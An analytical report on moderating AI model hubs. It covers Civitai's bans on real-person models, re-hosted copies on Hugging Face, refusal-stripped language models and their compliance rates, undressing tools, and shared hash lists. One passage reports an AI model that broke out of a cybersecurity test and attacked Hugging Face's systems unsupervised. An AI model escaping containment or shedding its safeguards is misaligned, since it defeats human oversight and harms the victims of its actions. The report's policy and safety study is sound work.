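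Hugging Face carried far fewer of these models. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 there in December 2024, though they left out rarely downloaded models and looked only at those named after two popular families of base models.

### Payment processors as enforcers

Sites that sell anything online can rarely do without a payment processor, which handles their card payments. On 23 April 2025 Civitai, under pressure from processors, announced new bans on depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and fetishes involving bodily excretions. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, models of real people could stay, but Civitai made them harder to find and stopped their makers earning money from them. The lost income was probably small, since Hawkins and colleagues found that these models had received about $1,500 in total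 tips on the site.

Civitai banned drawings of fetishes a month before it banned models of real people. That order is odd if the aim was to protect people, since a model of a real woman can do her serious harm, while a drawing of a fetish injures nobody in particular. The April list makes more sense as a list of what card companies dislike being associated with.

Despite the concession, Civitai told its users on 20 May that its card processor would leave in three days. A later note in Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says the processor "pulled out a day early, without warning".

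On 22 May, the day card payments stopped, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including portraits suitable for children and fan art that gave a film character the actor's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", meaning potential new payment processors.

The same announcement cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. These laws may have influenced Civitai, but they don't explain a ban this broad. A law about intimate images doesn't require a site to delete fully clothed portraits, and in July neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make nonconsensual intimate images. The payment talks explain both the ban's breadth and the one-week deadline.

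PayPal and many other companies had dropped Gab years earlier, and Gab kept operating. Civitai had more to lose because it sold memberships and an on-site currency that users spent on generating images. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hub, TensorArt, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors. Both hubs depended on companies that objected to the same material, so they didn't need to agree on a policy with each other, which fediverse administrators would have had to do.

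Pressure from payment processors only affects what a site sells by card. In October 2025 Civitai relaunched a separate site for safe-for-work material, with card payments, and kept adult content on the main site (Civitai, 2025). Many model makers also earn money elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 model entries, mainly pornography and copyrighted characters, to a shared price list and a record of 914 completed commissions. Civitai's processor did not control those sales, although the makers presumably needed some way to take payment. This pressure does not affect a volunteer archive that sells nothing.

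### Copies on Hugging Face

Some Civitai users started copying models before the ban, when the site first said that payment processors were pressing it to change its rules. They organised on Discord, where their group had over 100 members by late May. Civitai then removed many models sooner than they expected. One member told the others that "many thousands" could not be saved, according to Maiberg.

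In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of the models Civitai had deleted were on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of the deleted models with a file hash for each, and the reporter checked it against an index the archivists had built.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so roughly one in ten had a known copy on Hugging Face two months later. The 50,000 figure is plausible. Researchers had counted about 34,000 at the turn of the year, when users were adding almost 2,400 a month, and at that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May. One in ten is a minimum, and the true share could be several times higher, because the archivists were still uploading and nobody has counted the copies on other sites or on people's own computers.

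Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later the models were still up, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found one that made sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer sent the company the address of every page it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of the pages, but several others were still up, including one for a video model of the same actress. The model's description referred to a film she had made at 15.

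Transformer also found that a few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the material. Hugging Face had not banned these accounts, which still hosted many similar models that were not on Transformer's list. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

It was unclear which of the files broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found nothing in the site's policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues, reading a version of the same policy, thought its ban on content published without the consent of the people shown probably covered all of them. Hugging Face waits for users to report violations, so it needs a rule that they can understand.

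A year later, critics were also looking at Spaces, small applications hosted on Hugging Face that anyone can use in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics audited widely used Spaces and set up some of its own to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any evidence of moderation. These figures cover a selection of tools, not Hugging Face as a whole. Still, a Space is easier to abuse than an archived file because users don't have to download anything. Two days after the report was published, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what review a tool had to pass before the public could use it.

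### Counting models on eight hubs

Wang and colleagues studied far more than models of real people. They reviewed the policies of seven hubs and listed 17 types of use that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. They also took 99 keywords from the policies and searched for them on those hubs and on the index CivArchive.

The searches returned 42,906 candidates. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check each candidate's title, tags, description and sample images, and kept the 28,948 that clearly made images from text. They then used GPT-5 to identify which of the 17 types each entry advertised, counting a type only when GPT-5 gave it the highest confidence score. That left 23,947 entries, dating from October 2022 to May 2026.

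To check this, two people labelled 500 random models from each stage. The first stage was 92% accurate and never labelled another kind of model as an image model, but it missed about a tenth of the image models. The second was 90% accurate, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 94%. If that precision holds for whole entries, about 2,800 of the 23,947 don't belong in the collection. In one error, a description warned users not to use the model for political manipulation, and GPT-5 classified the warning as advertising that use. GPT-5 also tended to miss real people with uncommon names, who may be the least able to get a model taken down.

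The table gives the seven most common types. One entry can belong to several of them.

| What the entry advertises | Entries | Share of all entries | Hubs with a rule against it, of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses or props | 17,499 | 73% | 3 |
| Explicit nudity or fetishes | 9,623 | 40% | 4 |
| Copyrighted characters and similar | 9,065 | 38% | 7 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 25% | 3 |
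| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5% | 5 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4% | 4 |
| Likeness of a real person | 935 | 4% | 7 |

The paper's title calls all of these models "tailored for harmful services", which is misleading for most of them. Only three of the seven hubs prohibit the largest type, and Civitai isn't one of them, so a model can count as harmful in this study without breaking any rule of the site that hosts it. The three types that most clearly involve abuse make up at most an eighth of the collection, and less if they overlap.

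The total also counts every version of a model separately, and every copy on another hub. An adapter with three versions on each of two sites adds six to the 23,947, so the number of distinct models must be well below that. But the total also omits models listed without a description of what they do, because a keyword search can't find them.

The study found 935 entries for real people, and Civitai alone had more than 33,000 such models before the ban. This difference does not show that the ban worked, because the two counts used different methods. Wagner and Cetinic used Civitai's own flag, while Wang and colleagues searched for words taken from hubs' policies. A model labelled only with a woman's name would carry the flag, but the search could miss it.

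Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models work as advertised. They ran 170 of them and 18 of the general models they build on, and had another AI model score the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. On requests in their own speciality, the modified models averaged 3.42 and the general ones 3.07. This fairly small difference suggests that for many of these types the general model could already produce similar material. Models of real people are probably an exception, since a general model is unlikely to produce a good likeness of a little-known Instagram user.

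### CivArchive and the models Civitai removed

The hubs differ greatly in how much of their collection comes from elsewhere. The next table counts an entry as a copy only if the hub labels it as one.

| Hub | Entries | Labelled as copies |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 0 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 0 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
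| Hugging Face | 621 | 0 |
| ModelScope | 20 | 0 |

The copies come to 9,760, or 40.76% of all entries. CivArchive, which supplies most of them, publishes no procedure for requesting removal. About 69% of its entries link directly to a file as well as to the model's page on another hub, most often Civitai.

Of the 8,318 entries on CivArchive, 997 (11.99%) were models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through the index. These make up about 4% of all the models in the study, though the paper's abstract can be read as saying that 11.99% of them survived a ban. The 997 may also include some models that their own makers withdrew.

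Most of the index therefore duplicates models that the original hub still offers, so removing those links would hardly affect access. For the 997, however, the index may be the only easy way left to get them. The paper does not report how many are models of real people, and some may have broken the April rules on fetishes instead.

### A migration or a bulk import

More of the 23,947 entries date from April 2025 than from any other month, and CivArchive holds about 62% of that month's entries. Nearly four-fifths of CivArchive's April entries appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its new rules. Wang and colleagues call this a sudden migration from Civitai and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish.

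The timing suggests a reaction to the rules, but probably not by the developers, since hundreds of people are unlikely to have all moved their work on the same day. A simpler explanation is that whoever runs the index, or a few volunteers with a script, imported a large batch at once. The models would then have been on both sites, and the developers might not have known.

New uploads to Civitai also suggest that makers did not leave in large numbers. Wang and colleagues count 451 for April and 446 for May, a fall of about 1%.

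Those two numbers can't show that the bans had no effect on makers. The ban on depicting real people came on 22 May, so most of the month had passed before it applied. The researchers also collected data up to May 2026, and models that Civitai had deleted by then would be missing from both months. The figures do suggest that people who made permitted adult content kept using Civitai after the April rules.

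### What the bans changed

Before the ban, anyone could browse Civitai's models of real people by tag, look at sample pictures and see which models were popular. Civitai also ranked the makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard. After the ban, people had to know that an archive existed and hope that somebody had saved the right file. That extra effort presumably put off people who were only curious. It also bothered some committed users, including a prolific maker of nonconsensual pornography who complained in a Telegram group that the removals "really affect me". Maiberg did not expect the removals to slow such people down for long.

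Colglazier and colleagues studied defederation by comparing accounts before and after a block, but nobody has measured how much abuse Civitai's ban prevented. The number of surviving models would be a poor substitute because a few files can reach many people. In December 2024 the 197 models of real people on Hugging Face were drawing about 78,000 downloads a month, while Civitai's 34,439 had averaged about 570,000 a month since the site opened. The comparison is rough because the two sites may count downloads differently, but Hugging Face had well under 1% as many of these models and perhaps a seventh as many downloads. If the archived copies are anywhere near as popular, 5,000 of them are a serious problem.

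The ban could not undo the 14.9 million downloads that had already taken place. A lost model is also easy to replace. Hawkins and colleagues report that training a new adapter takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Civitai can refuse to host the new adapter if it recognises the person, but no automatic system will recognise a private individual who is not in its data.

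Civitai might have achieved more by acting earlier. It always prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse imagery and removing five to ten a month, so few such models can have had time to spread from Civitai. Its record on drawings was worse. Wagner and Cetinic found tags that usually refer to sexualised minors in about 5.6% of the popular Civitai models whose training captions they could extract.

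Models of real people, by contrast, accumulated for two and a half years before Civitai banned them. By then, a community valued them enough to organise an effort to save them.

The ban also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media points out that somebody might want those for satire. Civitai also removed models made with their subjects' permission. It said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let it restore those models.

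### The accounts behind the archive

CivArchive is an index and keeps many of its files on other sites, which makes it look hard to shut down. But 2,099 of its entries have at least one copy on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed the links and found that only 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 different files to 942 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face users publish their work.

The researchers' keyword search of Hugging Face had found only 621 entries. It evidently missed most of the archived files, and moderators who search the same way would miss them too. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so users who came across them would have had little reason to report them. But the index describes each model and links to the file, so a moderator at Hugging Face could work through those links as the researchers did.

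Hugging Face, valued at over $4.5 billion, can manage a review of 424 accounts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a similar bottleneck in the supply of models that make sexual videos of real people, where a few dozen distribution sites connect thousands of people who modify models with millions who use them. Hugging Face can act against its own users without anyone else's agreement, and CivArchive would lose those files even if it did not cooperate.

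The 3,820 files are spread across 424 accounts, an average of nine each. Wang and colleagues don't say how many files came from the most active accounts, so removing a handful of accounts could delete most of these files or only a small share. The 424 accounts cover only a quarter of CivArchive's entries, and the rest rely on files stored elsewhere.

Deleting whole repositories would have the same drawback as defederating from a large server. Two of the repositories hold an identical set of 9,982 files, and only 365 of those files matched models in the study. The keyword search may have missed some equally harmful files among the other 9,600 or so, but many are probably harmless adapters that somebody saved with the rest. Hugging Face could instead remove individual files, using their hashes to find every exact copy. It would have to remove them from both repositories, because either one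 could be used to restore them. It would then have to check new uploads against the same hashes, which it could also share with other hubs, as Wang and colleagues propose.

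## Hugging Face and models stripped of their refusals

People who upload refusal-stripped language models usually mention the alteration in the model's name, because their users are looking for it, whereas the people who archived Civitai's deleted models mostly left the descriptions blank. Hugging Face could probably list most of the refusal-stripped models it hosts in an afternoon. It has left thousands of them up, and its rules don't clearly require it to act against them.

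### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It also bans sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, and all sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company cares about consent both to what users see and to how the site represents people. Consent is a suitable test for a model of a real woman, who can refuse, but it gives moderators very little basis for judging a refusal-stripped language model, which imitates nobody.

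Two other clauses are broader. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an analysis by a service that monitors platforms' terms, users must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child abuse material or support for terrorism. On a strict reading, that would rule out many refusal-stripped models, because the uploader has removed a safeguard that the developer put in. Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it so strictly. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company also reserves the right to act on material outside its listed categories when developments in AI create new risks, so it could remove every refusal-stripped model without changing its policy.

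Hugging Face can take measures other than removing a model. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes several milder steps for models that users flag as high risk, and the policy text that ConductAtlas quotes also includes action against the uploader's account.

| Measure | What changes for someone who wants the model | Closest measure in the fediverse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower visibility | The model drops out of trending lists and feeds, but its page still works | Limiting |
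| "Not for all audiences" label | A warning appears, and one click dismisses it | Content warning |
| Gating | They must accept conditions or ask for access | Approving followers by hand |
| Disabling access | They cannot download the model from Hugging Face | Deleting a post |
| Suspending the account | The uploader can no longer publish there | Suspending an account |

Gating could give security testers access to a model while keeping criminals out, but on Hugging Face the uploader runs the gate and can set it to let everyone in automatically. Leaving control to the uploader makes sense when a hospital shares a medical model, but it also lets the person who made a dangerous derivative decide who is fit to have it.

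Most of these steps begin with a complaint. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. Other users can then add what they know, but a woman who reported a model of herself would have to do so publicly.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had to improvise most of this in 2022. That June, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight language model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He used bots to post thousands of the model's messages on the board without telling its users. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan.

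Hugging Face at first kept the model available for download but disabled the feature on its page that let visitors try it in a browser. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, criticised the bot experiment but did not remove the model over it. After more complaints, the company blocked all downloads, though many people already had a copy.

The case was awkward because a model can both hold content and be a tool with no fixed use. GPT-4chan had absorbed the board's language, so in one way it was like a very long offensive post, and a moderator could judge it by reading its output. But a researcher might have used the same file to train a hate speech detector, so a moderator judging it as a tool would have to guess who would use it.

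Model hubs have since tried to get around this problem with measures such as licences that forbid certain uses, restrictions on access, automated checks and policies drafted in public. These do little about models stripped of their refusals. Licences restrain only people willing to follow them, and automated checks can detect that a model was altered but not what users intend to do with it. GPT-4chan is also only a partial precedent, because it produced offensive text without being asked for it, whereas a refusal-stripped model can still write ordinary text, such as a polite letter, on request.

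### From 600 models to 6,000

The number of these models on Hugging Face has grown about tenfold in two years. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is now the most common method of removing refusals from models on the site. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models in July, but that count covers three of the labels that uploaders use, so it doesn't show how much the number grew after May.

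The largest count, 8,608 repositories, comes from an earlier paper, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which searched Hugging Face for 18 terms. One of the terms was "role-play", which also picks up models made for interactive fiction, so the total is not directly comparable with the two later counts. All of these counts include repackaged copies, such as the 73 versions of Venice's model. AI Forensics put the number of models on Hugging Face in July 2026 at over 2.9 million, so a count of 6,500 is about 0.2% of the site.

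In the 2025 study, the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads. Hugging Face counts repeat downloads by the same person, so someone who starts a new cloud machine every morning can add dozens to the total. Still, a moderator who reviewed only those top uploaders would cover most downloads, at least until other people uploaded the same files.

More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for ordinary home computers. Few companies would run a refusal-stripped model for customers. In October 2025, the researchers found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many inference providers. That check is more than a year old, and some providers, such as Venice, do see a market for these models. But at that time the hub mattered much more than the provider, because most people who wanted a refusal-stripped model had to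 download one.

### What the models will answer

The same researchers tested whether the alterations worked by giving 20 modified models and a group of unmodified ones the same unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation, criminal methods and evading regulators. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Size made little difference. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as others with 70 billion.

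These percentages measure how often models comply with requests, whether or not their answers are correct. A small model may give a wrong explanation of how to get past a bank's security, and the response would still count as compliance.

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, first run in July 2026, also tried to measure usefulness. Its testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. They asked each model one question at a time, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick it. They also compared the answers with what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time. About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would turn up.

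Two of the 27 were refusal-stripped models. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

Two models are too few to give a reliable rate, though both results agree with the 2025 study. The other models did not always refuse either. Across the whole test, models fully refused only 57% of requests, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated an openly harmful purpose, but with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. A terrorist willing to lie therefore gets help from an ordinary model about two times in five, and with a refusal-stripped model would not need to lie or keep trying.

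Much less evidence exists about what people do with these models, because they run offline and nobody keeps a log. The NPR story describes several people on X who said they had made pornography with them, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. Samuel Hunter, director of academic research at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, worries less about the information than about the tone. Some of the models he has seen respond to a bomb plot with cheerful encouragement, which could matter a good deal to someone with nobody else to talk to. His worry is reasonable, but no one has measured how often models respond this way.

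### One removal in October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model. The derivative was advertised in its name as a tool for offensive hacking, so it clearly fell under the ban on models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code.

Stokel-Walker looked at what remained a month later. The same uploader still had another refusal-stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The same account also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model. Other uploaders openly advertised models for cyberattacks. One described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that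 secretly record what somebody types.

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others up. It may have decided that the gated version was acceptable because its name didn't mention attacks. That rule would be coherent but weak, since an uploader could comply by choosing a blander title, and it doesn't explain why the openly advertised models stayed up. A simpler explanation is that only the removed model drew a complaint.

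Hugging Face's enforcement has looked uneven before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up models that did the same for Joe Biden. A co-founder personally deleted one of the Xi models, citing impersonation without consent, a reason that would have applied equally to the Biden models.

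Fediverse administrators are just as inconsistent, but a Mastodon user who dislikes one administrator's judgment can move to another server. Hugging Face's decisions are harder to avoid because it hosts so many of the world's open models.

### Between "unrestricted" and "designed for attack"

The word "designed" in the policy could refer to at least three things, and each would put the line in a different place.

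The easiest thing to check is what the uploader says the model is for, because a moderator only has to read the page. But a rule based on the stated purpose rewards uploaders for hiding it, which makes the models harder for moderators and researchers to track. GitHub, which hosts a lot of code that security researchers use to test for weaknesses, instead recommends that anyone who posts potentially harmful research describe it clearly in a disclaimer. When it restricts dual-use material, it aims to do so temporarily, and it offers an appeal. This approach is workable partly because GitHub can sometimes see when an attack in progress is using code from its site, whereas Hugging Face can't see how a model is used on someone's laptop.

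A second reading depends on what the maker did to the model. Somebody who only removes refusals has added no skill, while somebody who goes on to train it with examples of malware has built something for a purpose. A hub could test for this by giving the derivative and its parent the same hacking tasks:

added skill = derivative's success rate − parent's success rate

A large positive result would be good evidence of design. But the test would also flag models built for legitimate security testers, who want this skill, and it would not flag a refusal-stripped version of a very capable model, because removing refusals adds no skill.

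A third approach ignores intent and asks how much harm the model could do. In September 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. A rough calculation shows why the parent's ability matters so much. It uses

successes per 100 requests = 100 × share complied with × share of attempts that succeed

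with the average compliance rates from the 2025 study. The 12% is Anthropic's figure and the 1% is invented, to stand for a weak model.

| | Refusals intact (19.2% compliance) | Refusals stripped (80.0% compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (1% of attempts succeed) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Strong model (12% of attempts succeed) | 2.3 | 9.6 |

The numbers combine tests of different models and different requests, so only the overall pattern is informative. In this example, a strong model with its refusals intact is more useful to an attacker than a weak one without them. A hub that removed all refusal-stripped models would therefore spend much of its effort on files that hardly help attackers. If it instead focused on derivatives of the strongest model families, it would have far fewer files to handle and would need to test each family only once.

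This rule looks like the most workable of the three. Its main weakness is that the hub has to know which model a derivative was made from, and uploaders can leave that field blank. Somebody would also have to set the threshold and repeat the tests as models improve. For a strong model family, a hub could combine this rule with the first by requiring a gate for any refusal-stripped derivative and removing those whose makers advertise them for attacks. The hub or a trusted third party would have to control the gate, since uploaders have no reason to turn anybody away.

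### Running a model for the user

Hugging Face also runs models through Spaces, its browser applications, often on its own computers. It can in principle inspect each request and the resulting image, or shut the tool down. It can't do any of this once somebody has downloaded the model.

For its July 2026 audit, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task, nearly 500 in all, and had a language model read their source code. The 3% that had any safeguard checked finished pictures before showing them. None checked the user's request or uploaded photograph.

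Code without a filter would matter less if the underlying model refused such requests, so the researchers also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, to avoid harming a real person, and a plain six-word request to undress her. They didn't try to get around any protections, and seven of the nine models complied.

The researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. About 50 of the 1,081 requests sexualised a child. Recognisable people made up only 3.6%, so a ban on models of celebrities would not protect most of the people in these pictures, some of whom may not have been real.

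AI Forensics found that 73% of requests were sexual, and it regards that share as a lower bound for such tools because it had not advertised its own as pornographic. That may be too confident, because every request failed and determined users had a reason to reword theirs and try again. The researchers removed only duplicates. They kept no record of accounts, which protected users' privacy but also means nobody knows how many people made the 1,081 requests. Even a few dozen people trying to undress women in one week on a handful of obscure tools would be a bad sign for the popular ones.

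Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee sent a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, its senior Democrat, asking how many tools Hugging Face had identified as capable of making intimate images without consent, how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify the company. She wanted answers by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

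Hugging Face does not seem to have replied publicly to Hassan. According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged to the press a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on it, but also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, had told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes in and out.

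Both positions have some merit. Each Space is a separate program that its author wrote, and a general filter might not be able to tell which part of the traffic is a request for a picture. But Hugging Face can find the worst tools without reading every request. On 5 August AI Forensics, a small nonprofit, announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those able to produce such images. It built the prototype within about a week of publishing the audit. Hugging Face could run a similar test on each new image-editing Space and ask its author to add a filter before the public can use it.

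Without such checks, the company is left to remove individual pages when someone points them out. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED got in touch, though WIRED could not tell whether that was the reason. In June 2026, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* revisited the accounts identified in Transformer's 2025 investigation. Hugging Face had removed some or all of their material, but most of the accounts still seemed to exist.

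### Reasons to leave the models up

Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told NPR that refusal-stripped models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Hunter added that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. A model that refuses to discuss attacks or other crimes would be of little use for this work.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". The same objection could easily be made against Hugging Face, a single company that decides for most of the open-weight world. The objection is serious for political speech or sex, where companies' rules are often prudish, but weaker for ransomware, which hardly anyone outside the big companies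 wants to make easier to get.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that he worries about finished models being offered to everybody. Offering them makes less difference when the safeguards are easy to remove, and a hobbyist can now do it. Taking down ready-made copies would therefore stop fewer criminals, but it would also hinder professional testers less, because they can make a refusal-stripped model if they can't download one. It would mainly stop the least skilled and the merely curious, and with a strong model they may be the ones worth stopping. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusals helped make this alteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

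The best practical evidence for the defence comes from an attack on Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of the company's systems, then spent a weekend moving between its internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack carried out entirely by AI agents, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but it was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

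The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. None of the stolen passwords or other sensitive data in the log had to leave the company.

This is a strong argument for open-weight models, but GLM-5.2 did the work without having its refusals stripped. Hugging Face concludes that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before they need it. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

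No one has shown that the attacker was a refusal-stripped model either. Hugging Face did not know at the time what had powered the agents and thought it might have been an unrestricted open-weight model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published eleven days later, attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test, with no human directing it. The breach therefore provides little evidence about refusal-stripped models in either attack or defense.

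Weidmann told NPR that he was already working to keep his tool available if hubs remove the models people make with it. Peer-to-peer archives of models stripped of their refusals now exist. They pass files directly between users' computers, so a hub cannot delete anything from them.

Such archives limit what a removal can achieve, as the copies of Civitai's models did. Removal can still help, because a beginner is much more likely to try a model on Hugging Face, where it comes up in an ordinary search next to large companies' products and with its download count.

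### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. It expects to close the sale in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would give the chipmaker control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*). The inquiry concerns competition, and as reported, neither the department's questions nor Nvidia's assurances address moderation.

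The sale could still affect moderation. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, so it gains when more people run them. It also depends on governments for export licences and merger approvals, and a scandal over images of undressed children or ransomware would harm it much more than it would harm an independent Hugging Face. Nvidia is large enough to pay easily for the reviewers and automatic tests that Hugging Face lacks, if someone insisted who had the kind of leverage that payment processors had over Civitai.

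## A shared list of dangerous models and how it could work

When Hugging Face takes a model down, any copies on Civitai, Ollama or the Chinese hubs stay online. Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share identifiers or hashes of the models they ban, track where copies come from and go, and pass removal notices to one another. They describe this in one sentence, so nearly all of the design remains to be done. Fediverse administrators have already worked through many of the same design questions for servers, since every shared blocklist needs rules for adding entries, a standard of evidence and a way to remove entries.

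### What companies already exchange

One small list of this kind exists. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, keeps the hashes of models built to make child abuse images, for example by training on real ones. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) describes how Invoke, a company that sells image-generation software, uses the list. Invoke blocks uploads of any listed model and rechecks customers' earlier uploads when Thorn adds an entry.

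Invoke has never had a match, even though it counted 3,302 prompts that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation. The customers who wrote those prompts were evidently using other models. Someone who has a model built for abuse can run it at home and has little reason to upload it to a company that reads prompts and reports users.

The same technique finds far more on a hub, where people publish models. Civitai keeps its own hash list, blocks uploads of any file on it and searches its whole collection for copies once a day. It reports removing 258 models built for child abuse imagery and blocking 380 attempts to upload such models. But the list is internal, so if the uploader then tries another hub, that hub cannot use it to block the file.

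Both companies have signed up to Safety by Design, a set of commitments against AI-generated child abuse imagery that Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human launched in April 2024. The eleven companies in Portnoff and Simpson's report, which include OpenAI, Google and Meta, promise to remove models built for this purpose from their platforms and search results. Thorn did not verify the information the companies gave it. Of the eight hubs that Wang and colleagues studied, which include Hugging Face, only Civitai is among the eleven. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, found that model hubs do not consistently evaluate uploads before publishing them.

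Lantern, run by an industry alliance called the Tech Coalition, is a much larger exchange. A company that finds child sexual exploitation on its service can send the others a signal, such as an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour, and each recipient investigates and decides what to do. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* reports 31 participating companies, three of them financial institutions, and nearly a million signals shared in 2025. That year, signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. That is fewer than one action for every ten signals, probably because many signals concern accounts the recipient doesn't have and recipients check signals before acting on them.

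Model hashes would be a small addition to the signals that the Tech Coalition describes. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that it had begun using Lantern to share information about "nudify" apps, and the Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* mentions extending the programme to AI-generated abuse. The financial institutions could be useful too, given what payment processors achieved at Civitai.

Child-protection bodies mostly share lists of images. The IWF has over three million hashes of confirmed abuse images, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* says it offers AI companies hashes of known images and videos, but doesn't mention models. There seems to be no exchange between hubs for other kinds of dangerous model, such as refusal-stripped ones or those imitating real adults.

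### Recognising a model again

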